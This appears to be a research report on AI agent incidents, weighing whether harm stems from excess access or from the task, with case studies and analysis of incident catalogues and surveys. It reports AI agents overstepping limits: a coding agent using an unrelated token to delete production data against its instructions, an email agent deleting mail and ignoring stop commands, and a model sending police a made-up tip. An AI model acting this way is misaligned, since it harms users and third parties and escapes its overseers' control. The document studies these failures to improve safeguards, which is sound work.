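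In retail, task success often fell. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B dropped from about 46% to 21%. POLAR most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods, which customers had often requested. A simplified saga-style system that Kang and colleagues built for comparison produced almost the same drop. Both results fit the task view, because an agent that handles returns has to affect people outside the company, and forbidding such effects mostly prevents the work. However, task success doesn't measure how much harm a system prevents, so POLAR may have stopped some harmful mistakes that the scores don't reflect.

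### Where a deployer's control ends

Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it sends a payment, the bank carries it out, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 business workflows. Agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With a simple rule to retry after any error, 53.3% of all runs produced a duplicate effect.

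The standard protection is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Sah and colleagues attached keys to every request that changed something, but only three of the 12 services supported them. On those three, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. The keys raised the recovery rate for wire transfers from 65% to 100%. They had no effect on services that neither supported them nor had some other protection against duplicates. The main study used small models, and a better agent might check the account before trying again. But it would need permission to read the account, so narrower access would make a double payment more likely.

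Neither the agent nor the deployer controlled whether the service supported keys. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, similarly notes that payments, messages and records in other people's systems often have "no literal undo, because the agent does not own them". Only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed included any way to roll back what an agent had done.

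A deployer can still delay an external effect. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's actions into a single transaction and holds emails, payments and other external effects until it has checked the whole group. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also holds back irreversible actions, and compensates for reversible ones that have already taken effect. In both systems, the protection against irreversible effects ends when the action is released. Delay can also stall the agent if its next step depends on a real reply. For example, it can't give a traveller a booking reference while the booking is still waiting for release.

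The four kinds of action that Nannini and colleagues list as irreversible turn out to be so to different degrees:

| Action | What the deployer can usually restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change a production database | The records, from a tested backup or a staged copy | Time lost in the outage, and anything people did because of wrong records |
| Deploy code to a live system | The previous version of the code | What the faulty version did to users and their data |
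| Make a payment | Nothing after settlement, unless the recipient or the bank cooperates | The lost money, or the cost and delay of recovering it |
| Send an email to a third party | Nothing once the recipient has read it | What the recipient now knows or does |

Irreversibility is a poor reason to call database work inherently hazardous, at least when the deployer controls the data and can restore it. Tasks that require paying people or telling them things call for more care, because a backup can't reverse those actions. A deployer can still reduce the number of such actions or hold them for checking.

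A company doesn't always control the data it owns. The volume the agent deleted at Railway held the customer's own data, but the customer depended on Railway to recover it. Wrong data in a company's own database can also affect people outside the company. If an agent changes the dosage in a medical record, the hospital can correct the entry in seconds, but it can't undo the treatment a patient received in the meantime.

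Leaks also vary in how far they can be undone. If an agent leaks a password, the company can cancel it, which makes the leaked copy useless but doesn't reverse anything a thief has already done with it. A patient's leaked medical history can't be replaced in this way. Both leaks are irreversible in the sense that outsiders have seen something they shouldn't have, but a deployer who treats them as equally irreversible would miss how much easier the password leak is to fix.

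Some tasks on a company's own data are meant to be irreversible. If a customer asks a company to erase her records and the company keeps a copy it can always restore, it hasn't done what she asked.

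## Five incidents explained both ways

An agent may delete something because deletion was its task, or because deleting looked like a quick way to finish another task. Invented examples make the difference easy to see, but the people who know the details of real incidents usually have a reputation to protect, and their accounts leave things out.

We can compare the explanations by asking whether narrower access would have prevented the harm during the same task, and whether a different task would have prevented it with the same access. The second answer is too easily yes if any task counts, since an agent translating a memo is unlikely to delete a database. A fairer comparison is with a nearby task that the user might have accepted beforehand, even though it delivered less. Narrower access counts only if the agent could still have finished the job. We then apply the excess-access test by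 checking whether the harmful action required access beyond what the task needed.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, was the Railway customer whose production volume an agent deleted. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes the date 24 April 2026.

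The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging (test) environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix this, it searched for a token that would let it delete a volume, found one in a file unrelated to its work, and deleted the volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume.

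Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he did not know it could delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process produced "a token with more access than the work required". Both are interested parties, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway wants to host the products of people who use agents.

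Each may be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens limit where an agent can act, but Abdelwahab mentions nothing that limits a token to one kind of operation, apart from a login system for third-party apps. A project token made for the live site's domains might therefore still have allowed the agent to delete the live site's volume. Keeping the token out of files the agent could read would have been a surer protection, and it would not have hindered the staging repair, which needed no production credential. Access that the repair did not need therefore explains the deletion.

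It is less clear that a different task would have helped. Crane could have asked the agent only to diagnose problems and report them. But the agent's standing instructions already forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and an agent that ignores one instruction may ignore another. The agent wrote afterwards that it had violated "every principle" it was given, though this is weak evidence of why it acted, since the model composed the explanation after the event. Nothing in the original request suggested that it was dangerous.

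Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back.

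Other accounts still describe a permanent loss. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage without mentioning the recovery. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, where he wrote that he had waited that long for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. Mistakes like these are common. Wang and colleagues, who rebuild incidents to test their causes, had to correct 76 of 253 incident records.

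Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so it doesn't mention it. Abdelwahab's post leaves out an earlier case from Railway's support forum, where another customer had asked for help recovering a deleted volume eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned, so PocketOS could not have counted on getting its data back.

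Besides its 48-hour recovery period for deleted volumes, Railway began delaying the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer. Cursor and Anthropic had not commented when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

Security companies drew different lessons from the case. Alger (2026), in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*, quotes Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, who calls it an access control failure "enabled by unconstrained autonomy", and Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, who says that access control did not break down and blames guardrails that the agent could ignore. Each diagnosis suits what the speaker's company sells. Guccione also argues that narrower tokens alone would still have let the agent act irreversibly on a guess, which is true only of actions those tokens would have allowed.

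### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour disruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. It affected one of the division's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, cites four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

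Amazon attributed the disruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". An engineer's role (the set of permissions attached to an account) was misconfigured, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation.

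The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, while the newspaper's sources explain how someone or something came to choose it, so both can be true. The misconfigured role would have let an engineer delete the environment by hand, but an engineer might have looked for a smaller repair.

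Amazon also told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. That isn't enough to support the coincidence claim, which would be right if an engineer with the same role, facing the same problem, had been about as likely to delete the environment. Nobody outside Amazon can judge this without the engineers' request and Kiro's log.

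The newspaper's anonymous sources may have had their own motives. Amazon was pushing 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, and some employees doubted that the tools were useful for most of their work. The two sides also disagree about a second disruption, which three employees linked to an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements are consistent only if something did go wrong a second time but did not disrupt AWS itself.

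Narrower access would probably have prevented the December disruption. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said Kiro inherited its operator's permissions and that nobody required the second person's approval normally needed for such changes. Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that users configure which actions it may take (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Either a correctly configured role or a second reviewer could have stopped the deletion.

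A slightly different task might also have prevented the deletion. If the engineers had asked Kiro for a written plan, they could have noticed that it began with deleting the environment. But the excess-access test depends on what the task was, and neither side has revealed more than "certain changes". Most repairs to a running service don't require deleting its environment, so Kiro probably didn't need permission to do that. If the job was to rebuild the environment, though, Kiro did need that permission, and Amazon's explanation would fail.

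Neither account describes how Amazon restored the service. The company made peer review mandatory for access to production and added staff training. Peer review adds an approval step, which fits Amazon's diagnosis. It is also reasonable if the agent's judgment was at fault, because a reviewer can reject a bad plan whoever wrote it.

### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email inbox to OpenClaw, an AI assistant running on her own computer. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails, while Fortune (2026) says it deleted the entire inbox. The commands in Yue's screenshot targeted mail older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep,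 which fits TechBriefly's account better.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue says the instruction to wait was lost during compaction. She then sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer.

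The access explanation is very strong here. The agent needed only permission to read mail in order to suggest deletions, and with only that permission it could not have deleted anything, whatever it forgot. Yue presumably intended to let it delete messages once she had approved its suggestions, but she could have granted that permission then. Her instruction was supposed to work as an approval step, but it existed only as text for the model to read, so nothing outside the model prevented the deletions.

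The task explanation also has some merit. Yue could have asked for suggestions on a hundred messages at a time, in separate sessions. If compaction caused the failure, smaller batches would probably have prevented it with the same permissions, though she would have had to start each batch herself. The weeks of success with the test inbox also support the view that risk belongs to the combination of task and access configuration, since the request and the program were apparently the same and the size of the inbox made the difference.

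Yue was not sure that compaction was the whole cause. She had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Nearly everything known about the incident comes from her, though she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, and she called it a "rookie mistake". It is unclear from her posts whether she recovered the mail. The screenshot includes commands to move messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may well have been able to restore them.

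As a remedy, the agent wrote a rule into its own memory file, which 3DTested says effectively survives compaction. This makes the agent less likely to forget the instruction, but it still has permission to delete, so it could misread the rule or ignore it. Other users proposed raising the limit on how much the model can read, or having a second OpenClaw watch the first, but read-only access would have been simpler than either.

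### Claude Cowork and the iCloud placeholders

The verdict on the next incident is provisional because it rests on an outline, without a detailed account from anyone involved. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, deleted files after copying them, and its task called for the deletion. The copies were only iCloud placeholders. iCloud can save space on a Mac by keeping a file's contents on Apple's servers and leaving a placeholder on the disk. The placeholder looks like the file in a folder, but a copy of it contains none of the contents.

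Narrower permissions could not have prevented the loss without also preventing the work. Moving files and clearing out the originals involves deletion, so the agent needed permission to delete exactly the files it destroyed. A deployer could have restricted it to one folder, but these files would have been in that folder, so the excess-access test fails.

If the agent's sandbox kept it from downloading the contents from iCloud, *wider* access might have prevented the loss by letting it make real copies, though it would still have had to notice the problem. Two safeguards could have helped without removing a permission the task needs. Comparing each copy's contents with the original before deleting anything would have revealed the problem, and a filesystem that staged the deletions would have given the user time to look.

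The user could have prevented the harm by asking only for copies, opening a few of them and then deleting the originals by hand. That would have been a different task, not just the same task with less access, because it would have freed the space later and left the user with more work. Of the five incidents, this one best supports the view that risk lies in the task. But the same request would have been harmless if the Mac had held the full contents of every file, so the hazard came from asking for deletion where a copy could look complete but be empty.

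The outline does not cover whether the user recovered the files or what remedy anyone adopted. Those details would affect an estimate of the loss, but not the conclusion about access.

### The false police tip, July 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages described a homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description of the perpetrator (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

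The model had access to the live internet and could submit forms. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, since it could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but the model had to judge that for itself.

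Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic first noticed the tip on 28 September, in its test logs. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay unacceptable. The harm was small because a spam filter that Anthropic did not control kept the tip from the detectives. Anthropic's own precautions did not limit the harm, and the company could not withdraw the form once the model had submitted it.

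Anthropic could have prevented this by narrowing access in either of two ways. It could have blocked all form submissions, but that would have ruled out any example task that needed one, including ordinary searches on many sites. Or it could have run the model on saved or simulated copies of webpages, where a submitted form would reach nobody. If the purpose was to observe how the model handles tasks on webpages, copies would probably have been enough for most tasks, and the live connection was excess access. If the evaluation depended on how real sites respond, some live access was necessary, and the argument that the model had excess access is weaker.

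The task was also unusually open-ended. Anthropic chose neither the pages nor the actions, so it could not know in advance what the model would try to do. A list of approved pages would have removed this uncertainty and still produced example tasks. A Korean-language summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), relays the company's view that clearer wording about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have avoided some of the failures, and its warning that people routinely give agents vague tasks in everyday use.

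An instruction not to submit forms would probably have helped less than the approved list. Fortune reports that in a separate case, which Anthropic disclosed at the same time, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

Most of the details come from Anthropic, which made the model and ran the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases the company has identified had "minimal real-world impact". The company did not name the organisations involved, and says it gives less detail for that reason. The police department identified itself and confirmed the date and the spam marking, so the main facts of this case do not depend on Anthropic alone.

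Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Making both changes suggests that the company did not regard either access or the model as a sufficient explanation.

### Verdicts

Excess access explains more of these incidents than the task does, but the organisations involved mostly chose other remedies. Only Anthropic clearly removed some of its agents' access. Railway made deletions recoverable, Amazon added reviewers, and OpenClaw saved a reminder for itself. Amazon presumably corrected the role as well, though its statement does not mention it. Railway's choice makes sense for a hosting company because delaying deletion could protect every customer at once, whereas narrower tokens would protect only the customers who used them.

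| Incident | Narrower access, same task | Nearby task, same access | Was the harmful action outside needed access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Would have prevented it, if the agent could not read the domain token | Might have prevented it, but the agent had already ignored instructions | Yes |
| Kiro | Would probably have prevented it, by Amazon's own account | Might have prevented it, if engineers had asked for a plan first | Probably, but neither side has described the task fully |
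| OpenClaw | Would have prevented it, with read-only permission | Would probably have prevented it, with smaller batches | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | Would not have prevented it, because the task required deletion | Would have prevented it, if the user had asked only for copies | No (provisional) |
| False police tip | Would have prevented it, with saved pages or a block on forms | Would probably have prevented it, with a list of approved pages | Yes, unless the evaluation needed live sites |

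## What collections of incident reports show

Five incidents are too few to show which factor predicts harm, and they became well known partly because they were striking. Researchers published four much larger collections in 2026. These can show how agents go wrong, but whether they can also show which agents are likely to depends on how the researchers found their cases and what they recorded about each.

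Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files before they built YoloFS. Wang and colleagues catalogued incidents for ROGUE-AI, their system for rebuilding them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events and vulnerabilities. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group at Carnegie Mellon University, sorts 695 incidents by how the interaction between people and the agent broke down.

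| Collection | Sources | Main exclusions | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues: 290 reports, February 2024 to March 2026 | 205 issues on GitHub; the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database | Reports in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action | An AI agent, after the researchers had labelled 100 reports by hand; they reviewed its output |
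| Wang and colleagues: 199 eligible incidents, January 2025 to October 2026 | Six rounds of web searches by AI agents | Incidents that no decision of the agent caused | Two AI models, with a third to settle most disagreements |
| Kumar and colleagues: 487 records, 2022 to September 2026 | 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and the press | Deepfakes, biased outputs and most text-only jailbreaks | One researcher, with a second checking every record |
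| Wang, Zhu and colleagues: 695 incidents, 2016 to 2026 | Two public incident databases | Failures that did not arise between the agent and people | Two researchers |

Some of these choices affect the comparison between task and access. Zhong and colleagues left out cases in which a user asks for a deletion and later regrets it. Such cases are the clearest support for the task view, because the user asked for the harmful step itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues define an agent much more broadly than this report does, so their collection includes companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot.

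### Harm inside the agent's working files

Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 describe demonstrated attacks. The other 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets.

In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project, the folder in which the user had started the agent. In most cases, then, the harm was limited to files the agent was there to work on. This is a problem for the access view, because confining the agent to the folder would not have prevented this harm, and an agent asked to change a program usually has to write to that folder.

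The access a task needs does not always match the project folder. One agent was installing a tool server when it corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing the saved server configurations and tokens. The file was probably outside the project, but the installation required editing it. Other agents overwrote credential files inside a project or discarded work the user had not yet saved to Git, though few coding tasks require either action. To count the cases of excess access, someone would have to work out what access the task needed in each report.

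Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 31% were easy to reverse, for example with a Git command, and 29% took substantial effort to reverse. People are probably more likely to complain in public about a permanent loss than about one they fixed quickly, so the permanent share of all such accidents may be lower.

### Causes that overlap

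Zhong and colleagues found a cause in the model in 168 of the 290 reports, in the agent software around the model in 218, and in the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. The counts total 491, so the average report has causes in about 1.7 of the three places. They can't be converted into shares of the blame, for the same reason that credit for Lewontin's wall can't be divided between the man who mixed the mortar and the man who laid the bricks.

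The high count for the software is probably weaker evidence for the access view than it seems. The software's permission rules, command filters and sandboxes are all part of the access configuration, but the count includes the 83 weaknesses, and a report of a weakness often describes a flaw in a guardrail. Also, any agent that does harm has got past whatever guardrails it had, so an investigator who looks for a guardrail failure will usually find one.

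In the more detailed labels, rigid permission rules contributed to 130 reports, but they caused opposite kinds of problems. Some products let the agent write anywhere in the project, which allowed it to overwrite credentials and discard work. Others had rules so strict that users turned them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

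Sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to incidents in 41 reports. They blocked legitimate test runs and builds, so the software offered to repeat the command outside the sandbox, and some users eventually disabled the sandbox. Agents that stayed inside a sandbox could still delete any file it let them change. A deployer who only tightened the rules might therefore prevent some of these incidents and cause others.

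Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues use a label for hazardous tasks. The ROGUE-AI catalogue assigns each incident one root cause. Of its 199 eligible incidents, 72 did harm outside research demonstrations and companies' own tests. The most common root cause among these 72 was "wrong target" (23 incidents), in which the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount. The next most common was "unchecked authority" (21 incidents), in which the agent took a drastic step without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require.

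The labellers attributed 21 of the 72 incidents to unchecked authority, but this is not a count of the incidents that access caused. They chose the cause closest to the agent's decision, and could choose unchecked authority only if no other cause fitted. An agent that used an excessively powerful credential to delete the wrong database would therefore count under wrong target, so the figure of 21 probably understates how often a tighter access configuration would have helped. The category also covers both overly broad permissions and missing approval steps, and an approval step can be missing even when an agent has only the access it needs.

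The labels are also too uncertain to rank the two causes, which differ by only two incidents. When an AI model labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the original labels, it chose a different root cause for 17 of them.

### Accidents and attacks

The catalogue gives a much clearer result about attackers. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injections.

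Meta's Rule of Two and Willison's warning about the lethal trifecta are meant to stop injected instructions, so they address few of the harmful incidents. Least privilege limits accidents too, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend it. They also advise companies to keep production credentials in an account the agent cannot use.

The catalogue may still undercount attacks, because a stolen password may go unnoticed in a way that a deleted database would not. In 8% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, the user remained unaware. Security researchers found those cases, which typically involved stolen credentials. Researchers who demonstrate an attack also tend to warn the vendor, who may fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. Even so, 62 of 72 is a large enough share to show that an account of agent risk limited to attackers would miss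 a great deal of harm.

Eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more accident-prone, but reports of accidents could also have increased because companies used many more agents or journalists became more interested in their accidents.

### Autonomy and how cases become public

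Kumar and colleagues come closest to testing one part of the access configuration. They assigned each record one of four levels of agent independence, including a level for agents that need a person's approval before a consequential step. They also distinguished harm to a real person or organisation from a demonstration that harm was possible.

The analysis focused on 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action itself. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants and for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This difference does not by itself show that removing approval steps makes harm far more likely.

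Kumar and colleagues reject that conclusion because the records became public in different ways. Some describe attacks or accidents that happened in ordinary use. Others describe flaws that a security researcher demonstrated or reported to the vendor, usually before anyone was hurt. Their breakdown of the records makes the problem visible:

| How independently the agent acted | Records | Real harm | Came from attacks or accidents in ordinary use |
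|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Needed approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% |

The two percentages rise together. In the full registry, only five of the 285 records from researchers and private disclosures involved real harm, so a group made up mostly of such records will have a low share of harm regardless of what its agents are like. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full registry to give every level the same mix of sources, the shares of harm became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, no longer rising steadily. This correction is fragile because it depends on a handful of accidents and attacks involving agents that needed approval.

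Kumar and colleagues' registry cannot be used to test excess access, because the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records. Public sources also contained too little information to analyze the agents' authority or the reversibility of their actions. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. That conflict is less worrying here because they declined to draw an alarming conclusion.

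Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their 695 incidents. They argue that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on the configuration a deployer chooses, so the same model can fail differently at the same task. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, but would have returned a list if its configuration had only let it report back.

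That is convincing about the eggs, but none of their evidence compares the same model and task under two configurations. Their most common failure, with 261 incidents, is a "boundary violation", in which the agent does more than the user thought they had delegated. Often these incidents don't involve excess access. In one, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Two other labels are more relevant to the question. In 44 incidents, authority that a user granted for one purpose extended to others, and in 42, the people affected had no effective way to repair the harm.

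Wang, Zhu and colleagues found all 12 of their types of failure at both low and high autonomy, and infer that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails rather than whether it fails. But a type of failure could occur at both levels and still be a hundred times rarer at one. They accept elsewhere in the paper that their counts do not show how common any failure is.

They also list what the two public databases omit: the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person last intervened, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the outcome, and who was harmed. To compare task with access, a reader would need most of these details, as well as the agent's permissions.

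### The missing denominator

Better records of incidents would not be enough, because they would still leave out the agents that caused none. Suppose that researchers sort agents into groups, such as those with broad and those with narrow access. The number of reports they find from group $g$ is, on average,

$$k_g = n_g \, p_g \, r_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times agents in the group ran, $p_g$ is the probability of an incident in one run, and $r_g$ is the probability that an incident becomes public and the researchers find it. They can count $k_g$, but a deployer wants to know $p_g$.

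For example, suppose a collection contains 100 incidents, 90 involving agents with broad access and 10 involving agents with narrow access. Assume for now that every incident becomes public.

| | Runs with broad access | Runs with narrow access | Incident rate, broad | Incident rate, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| Mostly broad | 99,000 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 1% |

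If agents with broad and narrow access ran equally often, the incident rate was nine times as high with broad access, but if 99% of runs had broad access, it was 11 times as high with narrow access. The same incident reports fit both cases. A split as uneven as the second is quite possible, given the finding that nearly all automated workflows on GitHub had more privilege than they needed.

Reporting can mislead in the same way. Accidents under broad access tend to be larger and therefore more newsworthy. If they were nine times as likely to become public, that alone would explain the ninefold difference under equal use. Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. A catalogue full of coding accidents may only show that many people use coding agents and discuss their problems on GitHub.

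### The Teleport survey

A survey can avoid part of this problem by including organisations that had no incident. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports a comparison from one such survey. Teleport commissioned Eleven Market Research to conduct telephone interviews in December 2025 with 205 people responsible for the security of their organisations' computing infrastructure. The organisations had from 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* adds that the respondents were in the United States.

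Teleport found that 76% of organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task required. It describes the scope of access as the most predictive factor it found, ahead of industry, maturity and confidence in the deployment. Its chief executive, Ev Kontsevoy, concluded that the access given to AI is unsafe, not the AI itself.

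Teleport does not give the size of either group, but the overall incident rate of 59% implies them. If a share $q$ of organisations had over-privileged AI, then

$$0.76\,q + 0.17\,(1-q) = 0.59$$

which makes $q$ about 71%, or roughly 145 organisations against 60. A gap this wide between groups of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the survey, 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a human doing the same job would get. That is so close to the calculated 71% that Teleport probably used this answer to define the "over-privileged" group. If so, the survey did not measure excess access directly. An agent with the same access as an employee may still have far more than it needs, because the employee does too. An agent that does the work of several employees may need more access than any one of them.

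Teleport's count of incidents is also broad. It includes the 35% of respondents who had confirmed an incident involving AI and another 24% who suspected one. Its definition of AI in infrastructure covers chat tools for searching internal documents as well as agents that change systems. The same person judged both the access and the incidents, so someone who already thinks the company's AI has too much access may be readier to suspect it when something breaks.

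An incident could change how an organisation answers questions about access. After an incident, an organisation will probably investigate, find permissions nobody had noticed and tell the interviewer that its AI is over-privileged. An organisation with the same permissions but no incident may never have checked them. But an organisation might also tighten access after an incident and so move into the least-privilege group, which would make the gap between the groups look smaller than it was.

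The amount of AI use is a more serious problem. Suppose every agent has a 9% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its access. An organisation with two agents would then have a 17% chance of at least one incident, while an organisation with 15 would have a 76% chance:

$$1 - 0.91^{2} \approx 0.17 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.91^{15} \approx 0.76$$

If organisations that use AI heavily also tend to grant it more access, Teleport's survey could find more incidents among those granting more access even if access made no difference. The difference in use would have to be large to explain the whole gap. Teleport makes a similar argument about industries, whose incident rates ranged from 36% to 84%. It says the worst-affected industries are probably further along in adopting AI, not less secure. Greater adoption may also explain why organisations that were confident in their AI had an incident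 rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Teleport reports no adjustment for adoption, industry or anything else when it compares levels of access.

The survey also does not report incident rates by task. Organisations reported using AI for purposes including searching internal knowledge (62%), detecting incidents (50%) and automating compliance work (46%). Without an incident rate for each use, we cannot tell from the survey whether access predicted incidents better than the task did.

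Teleport sells software that controls access to infrastructure, so it had a strong interest in this result. Its press release (2026) mixes the finding with recommendations that match its products. *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026), a post on the company's blog, claims that applying least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x" and then introduces Teleport's framework for managing agents' identities. But the survey shows only that the two groups differed. Access plausibly explains part of the difference, since there are good independent reasons to expect it to, but the factor of 4.5 is not a reliable estimate of what a company would gain by narrowing permissions.

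### Usage data

Companies that run models could supply the denominator for an incident rate, because they handle agents' requests whether or not anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Around 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The last figure is probably too high, because Claude tended to classify calls as having human involvement when they had none.

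An agent may make hundreds of calls in one job. If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread evenly, a job with 200 calls would include 1.6 of them on average. They are more likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, but Anthropic could not check this because it could not link calls from its public interface into sessions. It also could not distinguish real actions from ones simulated in tests.

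The 0.8% describes ordinary calls, whereas the 40% that Zhong and colleagues found to be permanent is a share of cases where someone had already lost files, so comparing the two does not show that irreversible actions are fifty times as dangerous. Whether a deletion is permanent also depends on backups, which may not appear in the model's input.

Coding agents account for more incidents than any other kind in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, with 67 of 199, or 34%. This is not evidence that coding is an especially dangerous task, because software engineering also made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The comparison is too rough to show that coding agents cause fewer incidents per call than other agents do, because the catalogue covers many vendors and includes demonstrations, and coding jobs use a lot of calls.

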